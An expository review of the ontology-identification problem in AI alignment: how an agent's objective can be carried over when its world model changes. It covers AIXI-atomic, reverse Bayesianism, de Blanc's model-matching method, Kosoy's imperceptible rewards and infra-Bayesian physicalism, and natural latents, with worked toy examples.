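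None of the agent's hypotheses describes a world like ours, so when it sees evidence of protons and quantum effects, it adopts the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations. In that hypothesis, the world is made of indivisible atoms and contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do in practice, but the agent would have no reason to value the diamonds that we can see.

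An agent could also recognise that our world is made of quarks and still behave in the same way. Suppose it assigns probability p to carbon atoms being fundamental, and its utility function gives the same value c to every world in which they aren't. If D(a) is the amount of diamond it expects from action a in the worlds with fundamental carbon, its expected utility is

EU(a) = p × D(a) + (1 − p) × c

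The last term is the same for every action, so unless p is zero, only the worlds with fundamental carbon affect the choice. Similarly, a tiny chance that souls exist could keep Tegmark's AI filling churches. The agent would rather make one extra diamond in a world with fundamental carbon than turn Jupiter into ordinary diamond. AIXI-atomic rules out worlds without fundamental carbon, so its p is 1, and it makes the same choices. This is why Arbital describes it as caring only about fundamental carbon.

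### Before any new physics

A sensible diamond maximiser that learned about protons would redefine "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons" and keep maximising diamond. Arbital calls this redefinition *utility rebinding* and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc had already proposed a way to translate utilities between models with finitely many states.

A machine would probably need to rebind its utility function long before it discovered new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to break the function. For example, the machine might save memory by storing a crystal as "diamond lattice, 2 millimetres wide" instead of listing more than 10<sup>21</sup> atoms. Its beliefs about physics would be the same, but its model would no longer contain carbon atoms with lists of neighbours, so the utility function would find no diamonds.

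Arbital suggests that a utility function could search for a structure instead of a label. For carbon, it could look for things that are made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and that bond to four others like themselves. The machine could repeat the search whenever its model changed. But designers would have to understand the model well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it. The search would also fail on the lattice, which has no list of parts.

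A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the problem comes from the choice of example. Nobody would build a useful AI by writing down a physical theory and pointing to the diamonds in it. The AI would learn what words refer to from what it perceives, and could do so again after its theory changed. This is a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic, though the commenter agrees that making an agent care about things in the outside world is a real problem. But relearning a word this way works only if the evidence settles what the word refers to, and some discoveries raise questions that nobody had a reason to settle before.

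### Four kinds of change

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that ontology identification is really several problems, some much easier than others. In the easy cases, a law connects the old term to a new one. For example, physicists can explain heat in terms of moving molecules, so a machine whose goal is to heat a room can replace one description with the other.

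**One quantity turns out to be two.** Special relativity distinguishes an object's *proper mass*, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its *relativistic mass*, which increases with speed. Newtonian physicists used the single word "mass". The philosopher Hartry Field discussed this case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that the Newtonian word partially referred to both quantities, without definitely referring to either.

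Suppose someone in 1900 ordered a machine to collect as much mass as possible. The machine can collect 11 kilograms and leave them at rest, or collect 10 kilograms and accelerate them to 60% of the speed of light, which gives them a relativistic mass of 12.5 kilograms. The first plan is better if "mass" means proper mass, and the second is better if it means relativistic mass. At the speed of an airliner the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so the person had no reason to choose between them. Physicists now usually mean proper mass when they say "mass", but they adopted that convention after 1900.

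"Carbon" split in a similar way when scientists discovered isotopes. An atom of carbon-14 has two more neutrons than an atom of carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. If a unit of carbon-12 diamond counts as 1 and a unit of carbon-14 diamond counts as w, 120 units of carbon-14 are better than 100 units of carbon-12 only if w exceeds 5/6. An objective written in terms of indivisible atoms doesn't determine w. Yudkowsky's definition sets w to 1 by allowing any number of neutrons, but only somebody who knew about neutrons could have written it. Carbon-14 also decays, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. A utility function that counts how long atoms stay bonded already accounts for decay, but how much a carbon-14 atom should count while it lasts is a separate question.

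Arbital compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have many, but not all, of people's mental abilities. If we redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition would settle whether chimpanzees count as people, perhaps without anyone noticing that this was a moral decision.

**New outcomes appear.** The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, study how a person's choices should change when they become aware of new outcomes. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have considered reaching India, turning back or losing his ships, but not finding a continent he had never heard of. If his sponsors had given him a list of values for the possible results of the voyage, the list would not have included finding America.

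**Two kinds turn out to be one.** Suppose a machine gains 5 points for each probe it lands on the morning star and loses 5 for each one on the evening star. It then learns that both are Venus. The machine could average the two values, but then a landing would be worth nothing, which nobody intended. It could also keep both values and apply one when Venus appears in the morning sky and the other when it appears in the evening, but that would probably not serve the reason the values were chosen.

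**A kind turns out not to exist.** Suppose a machine has the goal of making people's beliefs more accurate. According to connectionism, the brain stores information across many connections. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if this means nothing in the brain has the internal causal structure we expect of beliefs, then there are no beliefs. Papineau (1996) points out that this follows only if having that structure is part of the definition of "belief". If it is, the machine has nothing to improve; otherwise, it can keep pursuing its goal with a better theory of what beliefs are.

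### Growing awareness

Standard Bayesian learning can rule out possibilities but can't add ones the agent had never considered. When an agent learns that it isn't raining, for example, it removes the states in which it is raining and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

Karni and Vierø construct states from acts and consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every available act. Suppose an agent can use either of two machines, each of which will produce a clip or nothing. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third possible result, such as a half-bent wire, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. This is *expansion*, because it adds states to the old ones. If the agent instead discovers a third machine that will produce a clip or nothing, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. This is *refinement*, because it splits each old state in two.

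In both cases, Karni and Vierø's rule of *reverse Bayesianism* preserves the ratios between the old probabilities. Suppose the agent thought one machine would produce a clip with probability 0.75 and nothing with probability 0.25. If it now gives a half-bent wire a probability of 0.2, the other two fall to 0.6 and 0.2, so a clip is still three times as likely as nothing. The rule doesn't determine the half-bent wire's probability. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

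Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent still ranks gambles over the old outcomes as it did before, so the old utilities carry over. They therefore assume that the old part of the objective is stable rather than proving it. Their theory also puts no limit on the utility of a new outcome. If a clip is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, a half-bent wire could be worth 0.5, 0 or −3.

In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent assign a utility in advance to outcomes it can't yet describe. This might help it decide whether to try an experiment that could have surprising results. After seeing a new outcome, such as a half-bent wire, it would still have to decide what that outcome is worth.

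When an outcome splits, the old objective constrains the new one a little more, but still only weakly. Suppose we treat carbon's old value of 1 as an average over all the carbon atoms that people had met. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14. If carbon-12 is worth 1, even a carbon-14 value of w = −1,000 would put the average only about a billionth below 1. So the old value is compatible with almost any w that designers might choose.

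### Objections to reverse Bayesianism

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) gives two examples to show that the old probabilities don't determine the new ones. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" have to remain equally likely, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. It seems more reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, and leave 0.2 for the other tenant.

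In the second example, a fair coin is about to be tossed. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The probabilities of heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of a lion should fall. The old probabilities had the same pattern in both examples, so no rule based only on those probabilities can give the right answer in both. Mahtani thinks the difference comes from attitudes we already have towards possibilities we haven't consciously considered.

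Utility functions have the same problem. Suppose all the clips a machine knows about are steel, and its utility function assigns 1 to having one in the tray. The machine then discovers plastic clips. Designers who wanted something to hold paper would give a plastic clip a value of 1, while those who wanted something to pick up with a magnet would give it 0. Both groups could have written the same original utility function.

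Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that a new possibility can be evidence about old ones. In one example, you know that tonight's film at the local cinema is either a thriller or a comedy, in a foreign language you speak badly. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before, even though you have only refined the old possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson make the same point about nineteenth-century physicists, whose confidence in various claims about the speed of light would have changed once they became aware of special relativity.

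A defender of reverse Bayesianism could divide this into two steps, becoming aware of the new possibility and then learning from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the second step would be odd, because it seems to happen spontaneously. They accept that the rule may work in the limited settings its advocates had in mind, but conclude that it isn't a general requirement of rationality.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, and argues that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can say how probabilities should extend to the new set. For objectives, the first stage may be harder, because it can include deciding whether a plastic thing is a clip.

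### An agent that never changes its ontology

An agent might never have an ontological crisis if its initial probabilities and its utility function use the same fixed ontology. It can change how likely it considers each hypothesis, but it can't consider one outside that ontology, so the utility function applies to everything the agent could come to believe. If its hypotheses are flexible enough, it can explain any observation in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic did with its giant computer; otherwise, its predictions get worse. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson takes a related view of human reasoning, arguing that people who become aware of new possibilities are getting better at telling possibilities apart, which ordinary Bayesian theory can accommodate.

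This reply is correct about AIXI-atomic, whose objective is in some ways ideal. It ranks every outcome the agent can conceive of, the agent can evaluate it, and it never changes. But it isn't about the diamonds in our world. An objective can therefore stay the same and still not match what its designers had in mind, because the agent's beliefs are wrong. Engineers who checked only whether the utility function had changed would not notice the problem.

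The reply also leaves designers to choose an ontology that is rich enough to describe whatever the real world turns out to be and clear enough for them to find diamonds in it. AIXI's hypotheses meet only the first requirement, and AIXI-atomic's only the second. Arbital suggests a compromise, such as models that state what causes what, so that a utility function could refer to "the cause of pictures of diamonds". This could still fail if the most natural model of that kind simulated some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it. The reply also doesn't apply to systems that learn their own representations, such as neural networks, because their ontology isn't fixed to begin with.

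### Ontological crises in people

Wei Dai's post *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. Its world model contains everyday objects, and its utility function is about coins. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it crashes when it receives particles instead.

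A crash may be one of the better outcomes. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 ranking by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the most dangerous result is a utility function that has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect.

Wei Dai thinks people have a similar problem, because our everyday models divide the world into ourselves, other people and "dumb matter". We treat pain as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. We avoid the problem by keeping our everyday models and our old values, and using physics only for particular predictions. This lets us care about somebody's pain without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. Wei Dai calls this "rather clever", but doubts that it would still work if people could have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

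LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai disagrees, because a former believer's other values can still apply to the world of people and matter that remains. A commenter replies that the loss could matter more than this if pleasing God had taken absolute priority. The believer could then have ignored every other consideration except where it affected God's wishes, and after losing their faith they would have to rely on values that had never determined their choices.

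Wei Dai also takes nihilism seriously, because evolution put our world models together haphazardly and there may be no principled way to translate our values into the terms of physics. Another commenter thinks the difficulty is that there are too many translations. We can require the robot's new utility function to make it collect coins in an ordinary house, but many different functions of particles would do that, and they could differ in every other situation.

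## Can an old objective be translated into a new world model?

When an agent adopts a new world model, its designers will usually want its old objective to carry over. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a rule that matches each state in the new model to states in the old one and assigns it a value based on theirs. Programmers would write a utility function for one model that they understand, and the rule would translate it into every other model the agent might adopt. De Blanc suggested doing this before turning the agent on, so that it never has a model in which its objective is undefined.

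### Matching two models

Like the workshop's model, both models have finitely many hidden states and grids of probabilities for transitions and observations. They can have different numbers of states, but they must have the same actions and observations.

For each new state s, a map f gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state r. The new utility function is the old one applied after f:

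U<sub>1</sub>(s) = Σ<sub>r</sub> f(r | s) × U<sub>0</sub>(r)

If a new state s certainly corresponds to one old state, it inherits that state's value. Otherwise, its value is an average of the old states' values, so no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst. Karni and Vierø's theory sets no limit on the value of a new outcome, such as a half-bent wire.

De Blanc wanted f to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, f should match each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. To find such a map, the method also uses a second map g, from old states to new ones, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Writing T for the transition grid of an action, A for the observation grid, and 0 and 1 for the old and new models,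 the requirements are:

- g T<sub>0</sub> f should be close to T<sub>1</sub>. Translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back should give the new model's own prediction.
- f T<sub>1</sub> g should be close to T<sub>0</sub>, which is the same test in the other direction.
- A<sub>0</sub> f should be close to A<sub>1</sub>, and A<sub>1</sub> g to A<sub>0</sub>, so that corresponding states look alike to the agent.

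(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each observation term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the grids. The conditions above follow the paper's text.)

"Close" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution Q stands in for a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(i) × log<sub>2</sub>(P(i)/Q(i))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and infinite if something is possible under P but impossible under Q. If an action certainly leads to a particular state under P, the divergence is one bit when Q gives that state a probability of 1/2 and two bits when Q gives it 1/4. The method adds up the divergences for every state and action in both directions, using each model's own grid as P and the translated version as Q. It then searches for the f and g with the smallest total by *hill climbing*, starting from random maps and making small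 improvements until none is left.

A commenter in the online discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the paper used this measure, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. The asymmetry makes some sense here, because one side of each comparison is the prediction that the other has to match. The reason for counting every state equally, including states the agent will never enter, is less clear.

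### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

The best result of ten runs was this map from new squares to old ones:

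| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two models can't simulate each other perfectly. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 3 to new square 4. The map f translates new square 3 as old square 2 (with probability 0.503) or old square 3 (with roughly the same probability). Stepping right then leads to old square 3 or 4. The map g translates old square 3 as new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 as new square 5. The old model therefore gives the correct result a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, a divergence of about 1.5 bits. The new middle square comes back as itself only 28% of the time when it is translated into the old model and back, so de Blanc's observation that this process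 nearly recovers the original state is true of the ends but not the middle.

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly, with its values changing from 0, 0, 0 and 1 to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The right end looks different from every other square, so the observation terms penalise any map that matches new square 5 with anything but old square 4. De Blanc considers this the most natural translation but allows that the agent might, less plausibly, stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

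Suppose the goal had been to stand on the third square. The paper doesn't consider this goal, but the same map translates its old values of 0, 0, 1 and 0 into new values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent will walk to the fourth square.

This could be what the designers wanted. In the old corridor, the third square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No square in the new corridor is both. The method assigns the highest utility to the square next to the right end, and roughly half as much to the one that is still third from the left. The old utility function doesn't support this ranking, because the designers had no reason to say which end they were counting from.

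The half credit matters when the agent has to weigh risks. Suppose one plan puts it on square 3 for certain, and another gives it a 50% chance of square 4 and otherwise leaves it on square 1. The first plan is worth 0.496 and the second 0.5, so the agent narrowly prefers the second. But the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of the published maps fits the two models equally well. Under the mirrored maps, square 3 is worth 0.503, and the agent prefers the first plan. The agent's choice therefore depends on where the hill climbing happened to start.

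Another commenter thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing and upgrading an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems. The third square partly supports this view, because the algorithm returns precise numbers without settling what the goal meant. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped it would lead to further work on the subject. The algorithm is also too slow for large models and doesn't cover continuous models or agents whose sensors change.

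### A sealed box

In the corridor, the two models really are different. Structure can fail to settle the translation even when they match perfectly.

Suppose a sealed box either contains a clip or is empty, and a lever on the outside switches it between the two states. Nothing the machine can observe depends on which state the box is in. In the old model, the states are labeled "full" and "empty", and the machine's goal is for the box to be full. In the new model, they are labeled a and b.

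We can match a with "full" and b with "empty", or the other way round. In both cases, pulling the lever swaps the states, waiting leaves them unchanged, and the machine sees a closed box. Both matches have a total divergence of zero, so we can't use any measure of structural fit to determine which state the designers wanted. A map that gave each match a probability of 1/2 would fit worse, because it would predict that a box left alone might change state. A successful search therefore ends with one of the two exact matches, and its random starting point determines which.

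If the new model assigns probability 0.9 to the box being in state a, the machine should leave the lever alone under one match and pull it under the other. We could try to break the tie by also matching the machine's beliefs, so that a state it now considers likely corresponds to one it considered likely before. But this would go wrong if the new model better explained how the box was packed and implied that the box was probably empty all along.

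People can easily say which state they wanted because a clip in the box is the same kind of thing as a clip on a desk. De Blanc's method can't use this similarity because its states have no parts. It might be able to if the models represented objects and the new model still grouped the clip in the box with the clips outside it.

### Objectives defined by experiments

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy tried to avoid translation. Her 2019 paper, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proposes reward functions that have a value in every ontology from the start, as long as the agent's actions and observations stay the same. The agent need not perceive the reward, but some experiment must be able to estimate it.

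Kosoy begins with a problem like the sealed box. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It always receives the same observation, so it can't learn this from experience. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects 0.5 per step whatever it does. With a discount of 0.9 per step, this adds up to 5, whereas an agent that knew which action was which would get 9.5.

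Her solution is to attach rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies how likely each series of observations is under every policy the agent could follow. Two states that give the same probabilities under every policy are the same instrumental state, even if they have different labels in a model. The reward has to be a continuous function of the instrumental state, and the reward for a lottery between two states has to be the probability-weighted average of their rewards.

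Kosoy proves that these functions are exactly the ones an experiment can estimate. For each function, the agent can follow a procedure that is certain to end and score the results so that the expected score equals the reward for the state it started in. The experiment may destroy what it measures. In one example, a paperclip maximiser pulls levers to shape scrap metal inside a box. It can open a shutter to see the clips, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins them. So it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and check only occasionally how well its methods work.

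The new corridor poses no problem for a reward defined this way, but designers have to choose the experiment. These objectives all assign 0, 0, 1 and 0 to the old squares:

| Objective | New square 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps from the left end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One step from the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| de Blanc's translation | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

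An agent can test any of the first three by walking to the ends and counting its steps. If the designers specified one of them at the start, discovering a fifth square doesn't change their objective. If they specified only a value for each old square, somebody still has to extend the objective to the new one. Kosoy acknowledges this and suggests choosing the extension that varies least between states, or the one with the shortest description. The first criterion usually leaves several candidates. The second might leave only one, but if the designers were counting from the left, they have no reason to switch to counting from the right just because it takes a shorter program.

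Kosoy's proposal, by contrast, rules out the designers' goal for the sealed box, because "full" and "empty" are the same instrumental state and so must have the same reward. Kosoy compares such a goal to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. The proposal does allow the goal of someone in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa, because they could in principle check the result, even though they may never see it.

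This restriction also excludes some goals that seem reasonable. A bodyguard robot might have to step in front of a bullet and be destroyed. After that it observes nothing, so every future without it is the same instrumental state, and the reward can't depend on whether the person it was protecting survived. Kosoy discusses several fixes, including an agent that relies on an outside adviser to tell it when a sacrifice is worthwhile.

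Designers also still have to guard against photographs held in front of the camera. If the experiment is to look at the tray, a photograph of a clip earns the full reward. An experiment that first removes anything in front of the lens avoids this, but designers have to anticipate the photograph to include that step.

### Objectives about computations

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) instead define an objective that ranks outcomes by which computations the universe runs. The list of possible computations is the same whether a hypothesis describes the physical world in terms of particles, fields or anything else, so the objective is always defined.

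Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something in the physical world depends on its result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later extension of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody ever worked out the product, no calculator displayed it and nobody arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the world would look the same whatever the answer was, so the universe would not have run the computation. The objective takes as inputs the true results of all the computations and the set of possible results consistent with the physical world. If 7 × 9 = 63 in every member of that set, the universe has run the computation.

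A procedure called the *bridge transform* works this out from the agent's beliefs about physics and computations. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two probabilities differ by 0.7, and in this simple case Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program has not been run is at most 0.3. Such comparisons make sense only if the agent treats either output as possible. The theory therefore uses an "infra-Bayesian" approach, in which beliefs are sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, and policies are compared by their worst expected result across the set.

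Kosoy and Appel considered giving each hypothesis a map into the ontology in which people state their values, but rejected the idea because an agent that favours simple hypotheses would then take some absurd ones seriously. Once a hypothesis includes a definition of "paperclip", a few more words can add that a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red. In an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives a similar example about observations. For an agent that thinks in terms of its camera, "physics changes when every pixel goes black" is a simple hypothesis, even though putting a towel over the camera would turn every pixel black. This is a good objection to maps that are part of a hypothesis. It applies less clearly to de Blanc's map, which is calculated afterwards from the two models.

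To specify a diamond maximiser, designers would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" is well defined and write a program that simulates it. The agent would try to make the universe run the simulations that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel say designers could define diamond by its everyday physical and chemical properties or by its molecular structure. These definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others, and neither is the "right" one. They add that the computations behind the physics the agent discovers may or may not include those that define diamond.

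The same problem arises in the corridor. If the designers' program simulates four squares, and nothing in a five-square corridor depends on its output, no action gets the agent to the third square. Designers could write a program that works for corridors of any length, but they would again have to decide which end to count from. When a reader asked how the theory identifies ontologies, Kosoy replied that it is built on the assertion that computations are the correct ontology, and that tricks are then needed to translate other ontologies into it. Most of the translation therefore takes place when designers choose the program.

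The theory handles the sealed box better, because an objective can depend on things the agent will never observe. If the new model describes how the atoms of a clip in the box move, a full box may run a simulation of a clip that an empty one does not. But if the model specifies only two states, a and b, the tie remains.

This success depends on a strong assumption about value. Kosoy and Appel hold that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the processes themselves. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a paperclip therefore counts as much as a steel one. Whether it should was one of Petersen's open questions about the paperclip maximiser, and the formalism fixes the answer before the designers have specified anything about paperclips.

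The original version restricted objectives even more. Its bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a computation, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal more computations. As a result, running more computations can never make an outcome worse. This makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, and an objective such as "as few paperclips as possible" can't be expressed. Kosoy replied "The short answer is, I don't know" when asked how the theory could then model people, who can imagine fates worse than destruction.

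The 2025 extension removes this restriction with a *conservative* bridge transform. It starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little computation as the agent's beliefs allow, so the agent can conclude that some programs are not running. The drawback is that an agent that knows nothing about how physics and computation are related will conclude that they have no connection, whereas the original transform leaves every possibility open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves open whether some list of reasonable requirements would single out one transform. Until someone finds such a list, the choice of transform partly determines what an objective rewards.

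### Two reasons for the same objective

As with the steel clips, designers can have different reasons for writing the same utility function. One group might choose the third square because a power socket is two steps from the left end, and another because a doorbell is one step from the right end. Any rule that uses only the utility function and the two models, however well it measures similarity, will give both groups the same translation, so at least one group will get the wrong square.

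So no such rule can be neutral about values, although its choice is sometimes harmless. A group that wanted the agent at the right end for the sake of whatever was there would be happy with de Blanc's translation. To do better in the other cases, a method needs information that the old utility function doesn't contain about what people wanted.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, get this information from people's ratings. They assume that a person values an outcome by its *features*. Each feature has a weight, and the outcome's value is the sum of each feature's weight times the degree to which it is present. The AI can use different features, as long as a linear map turns them into the person's features in a way that agrees with what the person believes on seeing an observation. The AI's features can then represent any objective the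 person might have.

In the corridor, one feature is "two steps from the left end", with weight w, and the other is "one step from the right end", with weight v. In the old corridor, the third square has both features and every other square has neither, so we know from the old objective only that w + v = 1. In the new corridor, square 3 is worth w and square 4 is worth 1 − w. The old objective doesn't determine w, just as an objective about indivisible carbon atoms didn't determine the value of carbon-14. Lang and Forré show that this kind of ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about what they observe cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Here, one rating of an agent that the person knows is on square 3 would be enough to determine w.

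But the person has to know which square the agent is on, and the agent's own view looks the same from squares 2, 3 and 4. Someone who sees only that view and thinks the agent is equally likely to be on square 3 or square 4 will give a rating of 0.5 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w), which is 0.5 whatever w is.

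## Do different world models share the concepts an objective needs?

Translating an objective would be much easier if different world models tended to contain the same concepts. Designers who wanted clips could then expect any model an agent learned to contain the concept of a clip. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave a well-known argument for doubting that different models share concepts in this way.

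### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, these answers fit "undetached rabbit part" just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit part, such as an ear. Quine thought more evidence wouldn't settle the question, because there is no fact about which translation is right.

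An objective can rank worlds the same way even after its terms are reinterpreted to refer to different objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes a general method for such reinterpretation. The method pairs each object with another, such as all of space and time outside it, and reinterprets every predicate to be true of the partner exactly when it was true of the original. The two changes cancel out, so every sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Since this includes "World A has more clips than world B", an objective that ranks worlds by their clips gives the same ranking.

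Problems arise if an agent reinterprets one word but keeps the usual meanings of the others. An agent that took "rabbit" to mean "undetached rabbit part" but counted in the ordinary way would count each ear and foot separately, and would value a whole rabbit above one that had lost a leg.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, also raised a more worrying possibility, that two complete theories of the world might imply all the same observations even though no reinterpretation of their predicates would turn one into the other. He called this an open question. The same question arises for world models. Two models could make identical predictions using different latent variables, and an objective stated in terms of one model's latents might have no counterpart in the other.

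### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's model. Alice and Bob have each modelled two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Their models meet two conditions:

- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>.
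- Mediation: each agent's latent explains all the dependence between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Once you know the latent, learning X<sub>1</sub> tells you nothing more about X<sub>2</sub>.

Alice and Bob can meet both conditions with very different latents. A latent satisfies a further condition, *redundancy*, if you can work out its value from X<sub>1</sub> alone and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

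Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If it is, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers.

The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so she can calculate it from X<sub>1</sub> or from X<sub>2</sub> and the two answers are always equal. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> independent, so the two answers are independent as well. But two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither of them varies. So once Bob's latent is fixed, Alice's latent has only one possible value.

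For the converse, suppose Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> itself, because someone who already knows X<sub>1</sub> learns nothing more about X<sub>2</sub> by being told X<sub>1</sub> again. He could equally use X<sub>2</sub>. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of X<sub>1</sub> alone and also of X<sub>2</sub> alone, which is the redundancy condition.

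Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two well-separated chunks each contain enough molecules for a precise estimate of the temperature. Once you know the temperature, knowing the chaotic motion of the molecules in one chunk barely helps you predict the molecules in the other. So an agent with an unfamiliar physics would still have to represent the temperature in some form, if it predicted the detailed states of both chunks as well as our physics does and explained the dependence between them. An order to keep the gas at 20 degrees would then refer to something in the agent's model.

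### Two cameras and two kinds of clip

Suppose two cameras photograph the same tray, which holds a clip half the time. Each lens has a speck of dust on it half the time, independently of the other lens and of the clip. The pictures share exactly one bit of information, which is whether there is a clip. Either picture reveals it, and once you know it, nothing else in one picture helps you predict the other. "There is a clip" is therefore an exact natural latent.

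Bob's model still needn't have a variable for clips. It might have one for whether the first lens has a speck, and another for whether the clip and that speck are both present or both absent. Either variable alone leaves the probability of a clip at 1/2, but together they determine whether there is one. The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains this information, but finding it may take some work.

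Now let X<sub>1</sub> be whether an object has the shape of a paperclip and X<sub>2</sub> whether it can hold paper. Half of all objects have each property, and the two properties agree 90% of the time. Alice can use the shape as her latent and Bob can use the ability to hold paper. Both of these mediate, but neither is redundant. We can measure the failure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss:

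| Latent | Most uncertainty left about the latent by a single observation | Dependence it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Has the shape of a clip | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Can hold paper | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0.53 bits |

The table includes the constant because only a constant latent is exactly redundant here. Every combination of the two properties sometimes occurs, so no latent that varies can be determined with certainty from each property alone. There is therefore no exact natural latent. If Alice and Bob both call their latent "paperclip", they will agree about nine objects in ten, but a maximiser working for one of them may have a reason to mass-produce the kind of object they disagree about.

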